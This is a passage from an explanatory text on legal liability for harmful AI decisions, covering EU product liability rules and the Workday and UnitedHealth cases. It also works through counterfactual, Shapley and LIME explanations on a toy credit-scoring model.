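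Suppose a manager at the lender ignores a warning that the credit model misreads irregular wages, but a seasonal worker who is refused a loan gets the same loan on the same terms from another bank the next day. The manager is to blame, yet there is hardly any loss to compensate. Strict liability makes someone pay for damage whether or not they were careless, so a manufacturer that takes every reasonable care but sells a product with a hidden fault still owes money to the people the product injures.

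The distinction matters because people often assume that an opaque model prevents courts from answering either question. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), for example, treats knowing why a system made a decision as crucial to determining liability, but whether it is crucial depends on the legal rule under which the claimant sues.

### One missed melanoma under three rules

A clinic uses the imaginary skin cancer detector from the previous section. The detector classifies a patient's mole as harmless, and the dermatologist sends the patient home. Eight months later the melanoma has spread. The patient has dark skin, and hardly any of the training photographs showed dark skin.

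| Legal rule | What the patient must prove | What the patient needs to know about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence of the developer | The developer took less than reasonable care, and this caused the harm | How the developer chose its data and ran its tests, and whether a carefully built detector would have caught this melanoma |
| Strict liability of the manufacturer | The detector was defective, and the defect caused the harm | How often it misses melanomas on dark skin, what its instructions promised, and whether a sound detector would have caught this one |
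| Vicarious liability of the clinic | The dermatologist was careless at work, and this caused the harm | Little more than what appeared on the dermatologist's screen |

In a negligence claim, the patient has to say what the developer should have done differently. Here the developer should have tested the detector on dark skin and collected more photographs when the results were poor. The test reports and the list of data sources would show that it didn't. Causation is harder to prove, because even a carefully built detector misses some melanomas, and the patient must show that such a detector would have caught this one.

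Suppose the detector misses 20 of every 100 melanomas on dark skin, and a version with better training data would still miss 8 of those 20. The developer's carelessness then caused the other 12 misses, so there is a 60 per cent chance that it caused the miss in this patient's case. That may be enough for a court that asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, though judges can be reluctant to decide one person's case on group statistics. If the better version would still miss 12 of the 20, the chance falls to 40 per cent. Every patient whose melanoma was missed would then lose, although the developer's carelessness had harmed 8 in every 20 of them.

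An expert could improve on these statistics by training several copies of the better version, since training runs differ, and running them on the patient's own photograph. If nine out of ten detect the melanoma, the patient has a strong case. Zhang and colleagues' method of estimating a training stage's effect without retraining might reduce the cost, but it would be less reliable. This work requires the training data, which the developer holds, but it doesn't require anyone to interpret a parameter.

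Under strict liability, a patient harmed by a melanoma detector doesn't have to show whose carelessness made it work badly. Barry Scannell, a lawyer in Dublin, says in Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* that a claimant can "simply demonstrate that the product was defective and caused harm", but proving a defect is harder than that suggests. European law treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. One missed melanoma doesn't prove that, because nobody can expect a detector to find every melanoma. A high miss rate on dark skin, with no warning in the instructions, would be much better evidence, so the patient still has to know how well the detector works.

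Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer hired and supervised them carefully. The clinic might have to pay if the patient proved that the dermatologist ignored a visibly changed mole just because the software had passed it. But if it was reasonable to trust the software, the dermatologist did nothing wrong and the clinic isn't vicariously liable. Nor is it vicariously liable for the detector's own mistake, since software isn't an employee and can't commit a legal wrong. Courts could extend the rule by treating a model as the agent of the company that uses it. Hilbert thinks agency law handles deployers well but finds it unclear how it would apply to the company that trained the model, which made the crucial mistake in this example.

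To decide who deserves blame, one would need to know who at the developer realised that the photographs showed mostly light skin, who asked for more tests, and who said no. That information is in emails and meeting notes. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues more generally that accountability needs access to evidence and understanding suited to the responsibility in question, and that understanding alone can't settle legal liability.

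For most of what the patient has to prove, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than complexity. Complexity is still a problem when the patient has to explain one particular error, or when the parties dispute whether anyone could have found a fault in time.

### The defendant holds the evidence

The patient needs the test reports to identify the missing test, but may have to persuade a court that something was missing before getting them. A claimant's lawyer may also have to pay an expert before knowing whether the case is worth bringing. Hilbert lists proving fault inside an opaque model as one of four gaps in existing law.

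In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the legal scholar Cofone matches each source of opacity with a response. If a model is too complex to explain fully, its developer can still describe the data, the error rates and the tests. If the claimant lacks the training to understand these, an expert can interpret them. If the company is withholding information by choice, someone should ask whether its reasons are good.

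Companies often give two reasons for withholding information about their models. The first is that people who know how a system works will game it. Cofone replies that this worry makes sense only if people can easily change what the system measures about them without really improving their standing. An applicant who pays bills on time for three years to get a better score from a credit model has become a better credit risk. The second reason is trade secrecy, which is more plausible for a model's design than for its record of mistakes, because a rival bank can't copy Nubank's transformer from a table of wrongful refusals by age group.

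Cofone also objects to the assumption that a company must publish everything or nothing. A company could publish how many people in each group it approves and refuses, give a regulator its detailed validation studies, and let an independent auditor read the code under a confidentiality agreement. In the melanoma claim, the patient's expert needs the photographs and the test results broken down by skin tone, and a court can order the expert to keep them confidential.

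If the disclosed documents leave the answer uncertain, a court can use a rebuttable presumption, which means that it treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. In the melanoma case, the court might presume that a defective detector caused the late diagnosis, and the manufacturer would have to disprove it. The usual justification is that the manufacturer has the model and the data, so it can investigate far more cheaply than the patient. The manufacturer may sometimes pay for harm it didn't cause because it can't prove that it didn't. But it chose to sell a product whose errors are hard to trace, so it seems fairer for the manufacturer to bear some of the cost of that uncertainty than for the patient to bear all of it.

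### How the European directive uses both

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, combines court-ordered disclosure with presumptions. It replaces a 1985 directive that already imposed liability without fault but left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

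A claim for the missed melanoma would go roughly as follows.

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the detector's result, the later diagnosis and published research on its performance on dark skin.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
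3. The patient must in principle prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
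5. If proof is still excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows that what the court is to presume is likely.
6. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The fourth step could reverse the result in the 40 per cent case. If the patient proves that the detector is defective on dark skin, a missed melanoma is the kind of damage to expect from that defect. The manufacturer could reply that a better detector would also have missed 12 of the 20. Courts will have to decide whether this statistic is enough to rebut the presumption, or whether the manufacturer must run an improved version on this patient's photograph.

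The presumption in the fifth step helps a patient little in a country whose courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, because a patient who can show that a defect is likely has almost won without it. It helps more where judges normally demand something closer to certainty.

The directive makes it hard for companies to avoid liability by blaming one another. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product. So can a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market, which may include some fine-tuners. The patient can recover the whole amount from any liable company, and the companies can then dispute their shares among themselves. None of them can avoid liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm, or by putting a disclaimer in a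 contract with the patient. These rules weaken what Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability", at least for the harms the directive covers.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence isn't available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within the manufacturer's control. So if Matthias's elevator manufacturer could still send updates, it couldn't use this defence on the grounds that the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

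A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. The test is objective, so a manufacturer couldn't defend itself by showing that its staff had never read the published research on the product's weaknesses.

### A refused loan is outside it

The directive provides compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage. It also covers the loss of data not used professionally and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. Financial losses are covered only if they result from one of these harms, as when an injured patient loses wages.

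A refused loan is therefore not covered. In the recitals, which introduce and explain the articles, the European Union states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability". Matthias's executive, who missed a meeting and lost money, would also get nothing. The healthy patient who received a false cancer diagnosis might have a claim if the program was defective and the distress amounted to a recognised illness.

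The applicant can still sue under national contract or discrimination law or under data protection law, because the directive leaves those claims in place. The applicant may have to prove that refusals disproportionately affect one group or that the lender used wrong information, and may also have to prove a loss. An applicant who borrowed €20,000 elsewhere at 11 per cent instead of 6 can show roughly €1,000 of extra interest in the first year. The loss is much harder to quantify for an applicant who borrowed nothing and gave up a plan to open a shop, and access to the model would not help.

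### Unready countries and a withdrawn proposal

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Many were far behind in August 2026. Reed Smith (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament and hoped to pass them in the autumn.

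The delay matters because an injured person generally can't sue a private company under a directive itself. In a country without a new law, courts would have to interpret the old one in line with the directive as far as the old wording allows.

National laws will also differ, although the directive mostly forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for difficult cases, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether this is lawful. Finland will also continue to refuse manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive allows. The *PLD Implementation Tracker* describes the disclosure duties and the presumptions as particularly challenging for German law.

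The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal that the European Commission made in 2022, might have done more for the refused applicant. It was meant to help people who sue under national rules that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed it. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems. It doesn't entitle an injured person to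 compensation, and parts of it were not yet in force.

### Whether strict liability discourages useful systems

Some opponents fear that these rules will keep good products off the market. Suppose doctors working alone miss 15 melanomas in 100, and doctors with the detector miss six. If the manufacturer had to pay for all six, but earned only the price of a scan for the nine it helped to catch, it might not sell the detector. More people would then die of melanoma. Businesses also worry about the presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes a meeting in Brussels in March 2026 at which business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws would increase the risk of litigation.

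The example overstates what the directive requires. A manufacturer has to pay only for damage that a defect caused, and a detector that works as well as people are entitled to expect isn't defective just because it missed six melanomas. The manufacturer risks liability if the detector has a much higher miss rate on dark skin and comes with no warning, and it is reasonable to want that product improved before anyone sells it.

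When a defect causes harm, someone bears the cost under any liability rule. If the harm amounts to €2 million over a million scans, strict liability adds about €2 to the price of each scan, and without it a few patients bear the €2 million themselves. The European Commission gave this reason for strict liability in the recitals of its 2022 proposal, where it called liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the recitals.

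Strict liability can also encourage precautions that a negligence rule misses. Suppose a new test would cost the developer €100,000 and prevent €300,000 of harm, but no other company uses it yet. A court might well find that a developer who skipped the test took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm, so running the test would save it money.

The objection has more force when a product's benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it, or when nobody can estimate the risk well enough to insure it. A small company might then abandon a system that would have done more good than harm. Governments could respond with subsidies or a public compensation fund, which would be better than leaving injured people to pay. But these arguments don't make a good case for strict liability for refused loans. A lender that had to compensate every sound borrower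 it turned away could reduce its bill by lending to people who can't repay, which would harm them too.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US discrimination case over hiring software concerns whether a claimant can sue the vendor instead of the companies that use its product. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports Derek Mobley's allegation that Workday's screening software blocked his applications for more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered them. US employment discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent.

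That ruling came on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so it did not find that Workday had discriminated. No court had found Workday liable by November 2026, and on Mobley's theory the employers are the principals and Workday is their agent. Hilbert mistakenly describes the case as one in which a court held a company liable as the principal of an AI agent.

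Later rulings have also concerned whether and how the case can continue. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to pursue them together, and more than 15,000 have joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that claims under California law could proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

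On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claim and to refuse to allow nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes from both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

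The last argument is about whether people can show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, which they must do to belong to the group. This is a much simpler fact than anything inside a model, but a rejected applicant normally sees only the rejection, so the proof has to come from the records of Workday and its customers. With a log of the applicant's number, the feature and the score, anyone could check this quickly. If nobody kept such a log, thousands of people may be unable to prove that the system they are suing over processed their applications.

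Workday's argument about configuration is stronger. If one employer used a feature to reject people automatically and another ignored it, it might not be possible to judge both in a single trial. But the claimants could ask for results grouped by feature and setting, which might reveal a common pattern among employers who used the software in the same way. If the judge refuses to let applicants sue as a group, that won't decide whether the software discriminates. Applicants could still sue individually, though few could afford to.

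### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

There is evidence against UnitedHealth's claim that nH Predict only guided its staff. Cofone cites an investigation by the news organisation STAT, which found that managers set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the tool's predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the finding is right, staff had almost no room to disagree with the tool.

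In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. Cofone notes that the court did not require the company to publish its source code. The performance records could show whether employees were penalized for departing from a prediction, and the review board's documents could show what the company knew about mistakes and when. No expert could find either fact in the model's parameters. The order covered only disclosure and did not find that the company did anything wrong.

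The case also shows why a claimant needs more than one alarming figure. The alleged 90 per cent error rate comes from appeals. According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean at most 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and the appeals would not show whether the other 99,800 denials were correct. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent and still be very high.

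A court could get a better estimate of the share of wrong denials without inspecting the model. Independent doctors reviewing 400 randomly chosen denials could estimate it to within about five percentage points. Cofone also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the tool came into use. The increase doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong, but it was a good reason to run such a review years before anyone sued.

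### Records that make fault provable

Both disputes concern what an organisation did with a model as much as what the model calculated. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) argues that accountability needs records of the whole decision process, because explanations of the model alone hide other causes of a decision and leave the affected person to work out what the explanations mean. The table applies this argument to the model that wrongly refused seasonal workers.

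| Record | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| Model version and its settings on the day, including the cut-off | Which model refused the worker, and whether the lender has changed it since |
| Inputs and output for each application | That the model received missing wages as zero, and what score followed |
| Sources of the training data, with known gaps | That the data supplier or the fine-tuner could have seen the problem |
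| Test results, including results for separate groups | That the lender never compared workers with steady and irregular incomes, or compared them and ignored the difference |
| Approvals, with names, dates and reasons | Who accepted the error rate, and what they knew at the time |
| Known failures, complaints and corrections | When the lender learned of the fault, and how long it waited |

The last two rows matter most for blame because they concern what people knew. The other rows may be enough for compensation. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends that before a system goes into use, organisations link each duty to such evidence and set a rule for who must act when a measurement crosses a threshold. For the lender, that might mean a named manager has to investigate if refusals of seasonal workers rise above 15 per cent.

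A company might object that keeping records of its failures will only help people sue it. The European rules reduce the temptation to hide those records, because a court presumes a defect when a company withholds relevant evidence. But a manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so this presumption may not apply to one that never tested its detector on dark skin. The patient could still argue that proof had become excessively difficult, or that the manufacturer had broken a mandatory safety rule, but only a duty to test and keep the results would fully close the gap.

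Good records also protect a careful company. Under the directive, people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable, and the right to compensation can last ten years. A manufacturer that deletes old versions after two years may be unable to rebut a presumption about a model it no longer has. Keeping everything is also risky, because the inputs contain personal information that a thief could steal, so companies should limit access and delete old records once no one can bring a claim.

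When a frozen credit model refuses an application, the most useful pair of records is the saved model and the application exactly as the model received it. With these, an expert can change one input at a time and find which changes would have turned the refusal into an approval.

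## How to explain a decision from inputs and outputs

Changing one input at a time requires no access to the parameters, but it can miss the effects of combinations. Two changes that have no effect separately can together turn a refusal into an approval. A model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs of inputs and more than a billion combinations. Researchers have therefore developed more systematic ways to choose which altered applications to run and to summarise the results. The best known are counterfactual explanations, Shapley values and local surrogates such as LIME.

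An input-output explanation describes how a model's output varies with its inputs. By querying a lender's model enough times, an expert can show whether an input affects the score, in which direction, and where the decision changes. The expert can't show from queries why training produced that pattern or who approved it, which is a matter for the lender's records. The explanation also applies only to the version of the model that the expert queried.

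### A credit score with three inputs

With a small enough model, a reader can check every explanation by hand. Suppose a lender's model calculates

score = 300 + 4 × income − 60 × arrears + 10 × years

and then deducts another 40 points from anyone who has arrears and has lived at their address for less than two years. Income is in thousands of euros, "arrears" is the number of accounts on which the applicant is behind, and "years" is the time at the current address. A higher score is better, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 500.

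The applicant earns €40,000, is behind on one account and moved in a year ago. The score is 300 + 160 − 60 + 10 − 40 = 370, so the lender refuses the application. An expert who could only query the model would see the score of 370 but not the formula.

The 40-point deduction causes most of the difficulties below. Without it, each input would add or subtract an amount that didn't depend on the others, and subtraction would be enough to explain the score.

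### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant which input values led to the model's decision, and which other values would have changed it if everything else had stayed the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to learn how the model works. In their example, the explanation tells an applicant that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have been offered one if it had been £45,000.

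Any refusal has a great many counterfactuals, so Wachter and colleagues look for one close to the real application. They search for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered application x′, and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalises missing that target, and d, a measure of distance, penalises large changes. The number λ sets the balance between them.

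1. Start from random values for x′.
2. Adjust x′ to make the total smaller. This reverses ordinary training, which holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters.
3. If the output is still too far from the target, increase λ and continue.
4. Repeat from other random starting values and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

For the refused applicant, these changes would each bring the score to exactly 500:

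- an income of €72,500
- ten years at the address
- no arrears and an income of €47,500
- no arrears and four years at the address

The last example shows why changing one input at a time isn't enough. Clearing the arrears gives a score of 470 and having four years at the address gives 440, so neither change alone would get the applicant the loan.

The nearest counterfactual depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical borrower is from the median, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs. Suppose the deviation is €12,000 for income and 4 years for time at the address. It is probably 0 for arrears, because most borrowers have none. The lender can't divide by 0, so it has to choose another figure. If it chooses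 1, the nearest counterfactual is to clear the arrears and earn €7,500 more, at a distance of 1 + 7,500/12,000, or about 1.6.

Suppose the lender's borrowers differ more in how long they have lived at their addresses, so that the deviation for years is 8. The nearest counterfactual is then ten years at the address, at a distance of 9/8, or about 1.1. The applicant would get different advice, although neither the model nor the application has changed. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object in general to comparing inputs this way. How widely incomes and years at an address vary among people is a poor guide to whether a particular person would find it easier to earn more or to stay where they are.

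A careless search can also return nonsensical values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, coded as 0 for White and 1 for Black. With the simplest distance measure, the search returned races of 0.3 and −1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation fixed this. The final explanations changed only the exam score for White students, but both the exam score and race for Black students.

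That result was evidence that the predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, race may still affect the score even if no counterfactual involves race, because the search may have found other changes that were nearer.

### Shapley values

An applicant may instead ask what counted most against them. Feature attribution shows this by dividing the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. The reference case might be someone who earns €50,000, has no arrears and has lived at one address for five years. That person scores 550, 180 points more than the applicant.

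Income accounts for 40 of those points, but the 40-point deduction depends on the arrears and the address together. The Shapley value, which the earlier example used to divide blame between two contractors, divides the deduction between these two inputs by averaging. The expert starts with the reference case, changes one input at a time to the applicant's value, and records how much the score changes at each step. The expert repeats this for every possible order of the inputs, then averages each input's effects.

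| Order of changes | Income | Arrears | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, arrears, address | −40 | −60 | −80 |
| Income, address, arrears | −40 | −100 | −40 |
| Arrears, income, address | −40 | −60 | −80 |
| Arrears, address, income | −40 | −60 | −80 |
| Address, income, arrears | −40 | −100 | −40 |
| Address, arrears, income | −40 | −100 | −40 |
| **Average** | **−40** | **−80** | **−60** |

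In the top row, the score falls from 550 to 510, then to 450 and finally to 370. The deduction applies only once both arrears and address have changed, so the one that changes second gets all of it, and on average each gets half.

The general formula for the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S of the other inputs. The score v(S) belongs to a mixed application that has the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i does. For arrears, this gives

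⅓(490 − 550) + ⅙(450 − 510) + ⅙(410 − 510) + ⅓(370 − 470) = −80

Paying off the arrears would raise the score only to 470, and the lender would refuse again, though the applicant might reasonably expect to get the loan because arrears come first in the ranking. The attribution is correct, because arrears account for the largest part of the gap between these two people, but it isn't advice on how to get the loan. The size of the share is also a poor guide to what a change would achieve. Arrears account for 80 points of the gap, but clearing them would add 100.

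Lundberg and Lee popularized Shapley values in machine learning under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved a uniqueness result much like the one for dividing blame, with the added condition that an absent input gets no share.

This result doesn't settle which attribution to use, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, because someone still has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. A model can't calculate a score without a value for income, so the practitioner has to substitute one. Different substitutes give very different shares, and each set of shares is unique only for its own substitute. The calculation above uses "baseline Shapley", which fills in the values of a reference case. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), at the American bank Wells Fargo, adapted this method to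 refused credit in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*.

Splitting a joint effect equally can hide a reason the applicant needs to know. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of a credit limit add 4 to the log odds of default (z in the logistic regression at the start), but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the pair, so a lender that reports the two largest reasons will name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either one of the pair would remove all 4. If the file had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

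The lender could instead rank each input by how much the decision would change if only that input changed. This fails when two faults are present and either is enough to trigger the penalty, because correcting one leaves the penalty in place and so neither fault appears to matter. The same method failed for two contractors who could each have caused the whole harm.

### Local surrogates

Another approach is to build a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case, and then examine the simple model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is useful to someone who wants to know how the score responds to small changes to this application.

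1. Generate many altered versions of the application.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered application, z′ is a simplified description of it, and f(z) is the original model's score. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the real application grows, and σ sets how quickly. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the formula short.

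The choice of neighbourhood can change the explanation a good deal. In the worked example, the altered applications could combine no arrears and one account in arrears with every whole number of years in some range, vary income evenly around €40,000, and all have the same weight. The best-fitting weighted sum would then be as follows.

| Years at address in the sample | Effect of €1,000 more income | Effect of one account in arrears | Effect of one more year | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
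|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +4 | −100 | +10 | 370 |
| 0 to 3 | +4 | −80 | +18 | 386 |
| 0 to 9 | +4 | −68 | +12 | 395 |

In the real model, another year at the address would add 50 points, because the applicant would reach two years and avoid the deduction. None of the three surrogates comes close to that figure. A weighted sum must give every year the same effect, so it either misses the jump or spreads it over the whole range.

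Two of the surrogates also get the applicant's own score wrong. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose as a rule of thumb, can cause this. Their Kernel SHAP method fits the same kind of formula to mixtures of the applicant's and the reference case's values, with weights that make the result equal the Shapley values. If M is the number of inputs and s of them have the applicant's values, the weight is

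(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs from M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so the fit has to match the scores of the reference case and the applicant exactly. With three inputs, the other six mixtures all have a weight of ⅓.

Researchers have also tried replacing the weighted sum. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses decision trees as surrogates, which could directly represent a rule like "behind on an account and under two years at the address". *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) fits curves to samples from a tighter neighbourhood, and reports lower error and more stable results than LIME on every dataset and type of model in its experiments. But the more closely a surrogate imitates the model, the harder it is to read, so one that needs 40 rules explains little.

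LIME has been most useful to developers looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, and was right about 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. Using LIME, they found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. LIME is often less suitable for explaining a refused loan. Nair and colleagues point out that a formula fitted to cases similar to the applicant's may be badly wrong for a very different case that was approved.

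### What the queries cost

| Method | Queries in a small case | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | 2,430 to try every combination on a grid for the applicant above | More inputs and finer steps, unless the search is selective |
| Baseline Shapley values | 8 for three inputs and one reference case | Each extra input doubles the number |
| LIME | 5,000 in an example by Ribeiro and colleagues | More samples, which the practitioner chooses |

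The grid covers incomes from €40,000 to €80,000 in steps of €500, with or without arrears, and from one to 15 years at the address. A full grid for ten inputs with 20 values each would need about 10 trillion queries. Wachter and colleagues avoid this by following the slope of the model's output, as training does. The lender can calculate that slope, but an outsider who can only submit applications can't. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) studies searches that use only queries, with a fixed budget for the language model that directs them.

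LIME's 5,000 queries to a model made of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

Exact Shapley values need 64 queries for six inputs and more than a million for 20, so practitioners usually estimate them. Several papers from 2026 reduce the computation needed for these estimates. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses the fact that Shapley values depend only on the difference in score between each mixed application and its mirror image, in which the applicant's and the reference case's values are swapped. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose the mixed application likely to be most informative. It is meant for cases where each evaluation takes a lot of computation, for example because it involves retraining a model.

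*ShapleyOG* (2026) combines the two ideas. It matches ShaplEIG's accuracy with up to 1,000 times less extra computation. It also beats methods that don't adapt when each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. A lender whose model scores an application in a millisecond gains little from this. The lender can also put related inputs into a few groups and calculate exact values for the groups.

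### Choosing the reference case

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who earns €50,000 and has no arrears but who, like the applicant, moved in a year ago. This person scores 510. The 140-point gap now divides into −100 for arrears, −40 for income and nothing for the address. Changing the time at the address has no effect because it is the same for both people, so the whole 100-point deduction is assigned to arrears.

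The address was the second most important factor but has now dropped out of the explanation. The model still uses it, and the applicant would have got the loan with ten years at that address. A factor's share can be zero just because the applicant and the reference case have the same value for it. The lender could average the results for the two reference cases, but the shares would then be −90 for arrears, −40 for income and −30 for the address, which makes income the second most important factor.

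Nair and colleagues list several ways to choose the reference case. Lenders commonly use a case with very favourable values for every input. They could also use the median or another percentile, or the point nearest to the applicant at which the decision changes, which amounts to a counterfactual. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference case close to the approval threshold, because a refused applicant wants to know why they fell short of approval rather than why they differ from an ideal customer. Official guidance on the US credit rules gives a similar method as one example and comparison with all applicants as another.

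This is sensible but still allows more than one answer, because two of the applicant's counterfactuals score exactly 500. The shares are −100 for arrears and −30 for income when measured against the counterfactual with no arrears and an income of €47,500. They are −80 for arrears and −50 for the address when measured against the one with no arrears and four years at the address. A lender that gave two reasons would report arrears and income in the first case, and arrears and the address in the second.

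In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit records to measure how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason for a refusal. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random applicants who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 most similar ones. The main reason changed for 32 per cent of refusals. When they kept the comparison group the same but replaced the trained model with the true risk formula that had generated the data, the main reason changed for only about 7 per cent. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group therefore changed the main reason more often than the model's errors did.

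They picked one applicant to describe in detail because the change was unusually large. The applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of a credit limit. When the applicant was compared with random passing applicants, who on average used the same share of their limits, missed payments contributed 1.87 to the gap in log odds and credit use contributed −0.07. The total gap was 1.76, because other inputs counted in the applicant's favour. The most similar passing applicants had all missed payments too, but on average they used 27 per cent of their limits. In the comparison with them, credit use contributed 1.14 and missed payments 0.61.

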